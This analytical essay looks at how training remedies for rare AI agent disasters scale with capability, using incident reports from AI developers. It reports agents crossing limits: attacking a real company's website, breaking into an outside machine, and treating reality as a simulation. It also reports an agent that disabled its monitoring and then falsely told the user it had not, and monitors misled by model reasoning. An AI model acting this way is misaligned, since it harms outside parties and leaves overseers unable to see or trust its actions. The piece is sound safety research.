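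In the September assessment, Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation, the reverse of the usual worry that a model will behave well in tests and badly in real use. Anthropic concluded that this was biased reasoning, not simple confusion. Separate copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise them as real. When researchers edited the transcript to make the reality clearer, the model acknowledged more possible harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

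In the recreated tests, too, Mythos 5's written reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it described the computer systems as real but the people as bots or actors. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did severe harm in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after writing that the environment was simulated. Because it was in fact simulated, it is hard to tell what they would do in a real system.

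Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure, because most training environments are artificial. In about one in 4,000 reinforcement learning episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying the setting was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable. The behaviour became less common as training went on.

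Adding more staged disasters to training could strengthen an agent's assumption that the setting is fake, if the agent can earn reward by using that as an excuse for a harmful act. A developer can reduce the risk by penalising the act equally whether or not the agent says the setting is fake.

Training on staged scenarios can still help. Some of Anthropic's training environments make an ordinary task impossible for a legitimate reason and reward the model only for accepting failure. Researchers continued training a version of Mythos 5 from midway through its training, using more alignment environments, including ones like these. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher means more biased, fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. The test scenarios were also simulated, so this is good evidence that the training carries over to new simulations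 but weaker evidence that it carries over to real systems.

### What caused the incidents

None of these incidents shows that disasters were missing or too rare in training. Anthropic found no single root cause of the biased reasoning. It suspects that reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect reward in ways its designers didn't intend, explains much of why some of its models tried to break out of a test environment more often than others. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to reward hack carried out a simulated attack on another company in 38% of runs, while the production models never did.

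A training decision probably also contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one without early alignment environments, partly because employees found it more usable. There was also weak evidence that those environments made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers removing them a mistake.

Undersampling could still have contributed. A sandboxed training episode can't contain harm to a real company, so the model learns about such harm only through the penalties its designers include. To test this explanation, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with many more examples of the relevant harm. The comparison of Mythos 5 with and without more alignment environments comes close, but those environments taught the model to respect limits in general.

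OpenAI's October 2026 incidents have other possible explanations. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that turned off automatic alerts to the security team during a repair job, citing an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search. Another agent, which was moving a program to a new system, removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the incidents arose in internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't rank them among its most severe.

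Whatever their cause, incidents like these threaten the data that the remedies need. If an agent switches off logging in nine out of ten failures, the measured failure rate is a tenth of the true one. A better objective or estimator can't recover failures that were never logged, so the developer has to keep the monitor where the agent can't change it.

### Objectives and oversampling

Risk-averse objectives, including CVaR, give more weight to disasters already in the sample, but a more capable agent's sample usually contains fewer of them. For a disaster that occurs once in ten million episodes, every training batch would need 30 million episodes to be likely to include one.

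Disasters are easier to identify among the worst episodes of a more capable agent. If an agent fails one task in ten, ordinary failures can fill the worst 1% of its episodes, and a capped reward may score a disaster no lower than those failures. An agent that fails one task in 10,000 has few ordinary failures, so a disaster stands out if one occurs.

Longer tasks create a different problem for any objective based on the return. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Harm that is ill-defined or slow to confirm causes the same problem. If an agent introduces a security flaw that nobody exploits for a month, the episode's return will look normal, however often such episodes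 appear in training.

Oversampling works better when the agent doesn't cause the disaster. The probability of a storm or a failed network link doesn't depend on the agent's skill, so the developer can reuse the same event and true probability for each new version. But a software agent causes most of its possible disasters itself, for example by deleting a database or leaking a password. The probability of these disasters can change with every update, and the developer has to list them before oversampling them.

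Importance weighting also becomes harder on long tasks. One of Anthropic's incident transcripts contains more than 2,000 actions. Suppose each action in a task that long has a one-in-100,000 chance of starting a disaster.

| Simulated chance per action | Share of simulated runs with no disaster | Weight of such a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (natural) | 98% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 540 million | 530 million |

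A chance of one in 100 makes the weights useless here. The developer has to either raise the chance only slightly or raise it only at a few dangerous moments. The second option requires knowing which moments are dangerous.

### Adversaries and failure predictors

An adversary may be the one remedy that improves automatically as agents do, because developers can build it from the same technology. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable adversaries to find more of the levels that expose a wrong goal. They assume that the agent can then train on those levels. They suggest that simulators, generative models of environments and learned world models could provide a wide range of levels. They say that if every level available before deployment hides the problem, the developer may need a different approach, such as asking an expert.

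A model that is good at completing tasks may not be equally good at designing them. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. This is a reason to doubt that an adversary will keep pace with an agent on open-ended work, although the evaluations were not searches for disasters, and an adversary that adjusts a maze needs much less judgement.

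Long tasks also make regret harder to measure. The most reliable results in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes used the exact best possible return, which nobody can calculate for a week of software development. For such tasks the adversary must use an estimate, and a poor estimate can lead it to skip the most useful levels.

A stronger adversary makes incorrect rewards more dangerous because it is better at finding the levels where the reward is wrong. If a flaw in one level lets an agent collect reward by breaking out of its test environment, an agent that stays inside has high regret on that level, so the adversary will keep choosing it. The reward-hacking version of Opus 4.8 is an example of what such training can produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels and encourage safe behaviour there, instead of trusting the reward.

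Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor on weaker versions of an agent. Its accuracy depends on the final agent failing in similar situations. This assumption is reasonable when the weaker versions were saved during the same training run, but riskier when the final agent is a new generation of model.

A rough check comes from an Anthropic experiment in which researchers restarted three incident transcripts just before a harmful step and let various models take the next turn. On the Mythos 5 transcript, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, while most older models declined in 53% to 67% of replays. On a transcript from an internal research model, Opus 4.6 declined about 85% of the time, but Opus 5 almost never did. A predictor trained on Opus 4.6 would therefore have rated one of Opus 5's worst situations as fairly safe.

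Each model continued another model's work for only one turn, and Anthropic warns that such replays don't reliably show how a model would behave if it had started the task itself. Still, the replays suggest that a developer should retrain the predictor for each generation and keep running some random tests.

### Asking for help

Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations after deployment, so they should recognise them and ask a mentor for help. This works only if the agent notices when it needs help and the mentor is available and able to judge the situation.

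Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website during a security test without noticing that it lacked authorization. When Anthropic replayed the key moments, the model's reasoning raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When asked directly whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time. But when the researchers then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. Because the model could recognize the limits of its authorization when questioned but rarely considered them on its own, a fixed check before any irreversible action might achieve more than waiting for the agent to feel unsure.

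In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort, but a configuration error blocked the command and nobody was there to respond. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also looked for other machines and broke into one that belonged to an outside party.

A capable agent can also mislead whoever is judging it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts for sabotage and recklessness, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it was given the model's reasoning, which contained repeated claims that the environment was simulated, and about half when the reasoning was removed. A human mentor who hears only the agent's account could make the same mistake, so it is safer to show mentors the evidence before the agent's explanation.

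Plaut and colleagues guarantee that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. This guarantee is strong for a trainee surgeon's robot supervised by an experienced surgeon, but weaker for an agent that writes thousands of lines of code an hour, because no mentor can foresee the effects of every line.

### Why capability might help

Plaut and colleagues use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to illustrate why agents need outside help. An agent faces two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further information, the agent can't tell which is which, however intelligent it is.

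But capable agents usually start with some information. A language model that knows how bridges fail can look up the load limit, estimate the weight of its lorry and take the slow route, even if no episode contained a collapse. If an agent recognised 99% of such dangers before acting, it would reduce the 100 disasters expected in a billion episodes to one. Better simulators would also help, because developers could stage accidents that today's simulators leave out.

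Results from recent models provide some support for this view. Anthropic tested models on simulated tasks that they could complete only by probing or crossing a boundary. It found that Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the models tested, in none. OpenAI reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

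Capability alone doesn't explain these improvements. Mythos 5 crossed boundaries more often than Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8, and Anthropic attributes the later progress largely to changes in training. Both results also concern fairly common failures. Even 54,000 tasks with no flags wouldn't rule out a failure rate of one in 18,000, which is more than 500 times the rate in the opening example.

The dangers that a capable agent fails to foresee may also be the most harmful ones to leave uncorrected. Every copy of a model has the same gaps in its knowledge, so a condition that makes one copy fail may make thousands fail on the same day. A failure rate measured over independent episodes does not capture the risk of simultaneous failures.

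### Comparing the remedies

None of the experiments in the earlier sections compares several kinds of remedy across a range of model sizes, though a few compare sizes for a single remedy. RePULSe helped more broadly in the larger of two models. In another experiment, the smallest of four models hardly learned to decline unanswerable maths problems. The comparisons of successive Claude and GPT models don't isolate the effect of capability either, because the developers changed the training along with the model.

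Researchers could test the remedies directly by training models of several sizes on the same tasks, with a planted disaster of known probability. They would give each remedy the same computing budget, then count disasters in conditions the models couldn't distinguish from ordinary use. That last requirement gets harder to meet as models improve.

The ratings below are for the evidence on how an agent's capability affects each remedy. This evidence is generally weaker than the evidence that the remedy works at all.

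| Remedy | Main assumption | Likely effect of greater capability | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse objectives and CVaR | The sample contains disasters | Less useful, because disasters become scarcer in training | Strong for the scarcity, which follows from the arithmetic; untested across model sizes |
| Oversampling | The developer can name the event, and its probability doesn't depend on the agent | Little change for outside events such as storms; less useful for harm the agent does itself | Moderate, from calculation |
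| Adversarial environments | Levels are realistic, rewards are correct and regret is measurable | Mixed: stronger adversaries, but harder tasks to simulate and score | Weak: small mazes, and one test in which models designed poor evaluations |
| Failure predictors | New agents fail in the same situations as old ones | Less reliable from one generation to the next | Weak: single-turn replays of three transcripts |
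| Asking for help | The agent notices when it needs help, and the mentor can judge | Mixed: agents may recognise more dangers, but mentors can check less of their work | Weak: a handful of incidents |
| Training on knowledge and reasons | The agent applies what it knows when it acts | Probably more useful | Moderate for common failures; very little for rare disasters |
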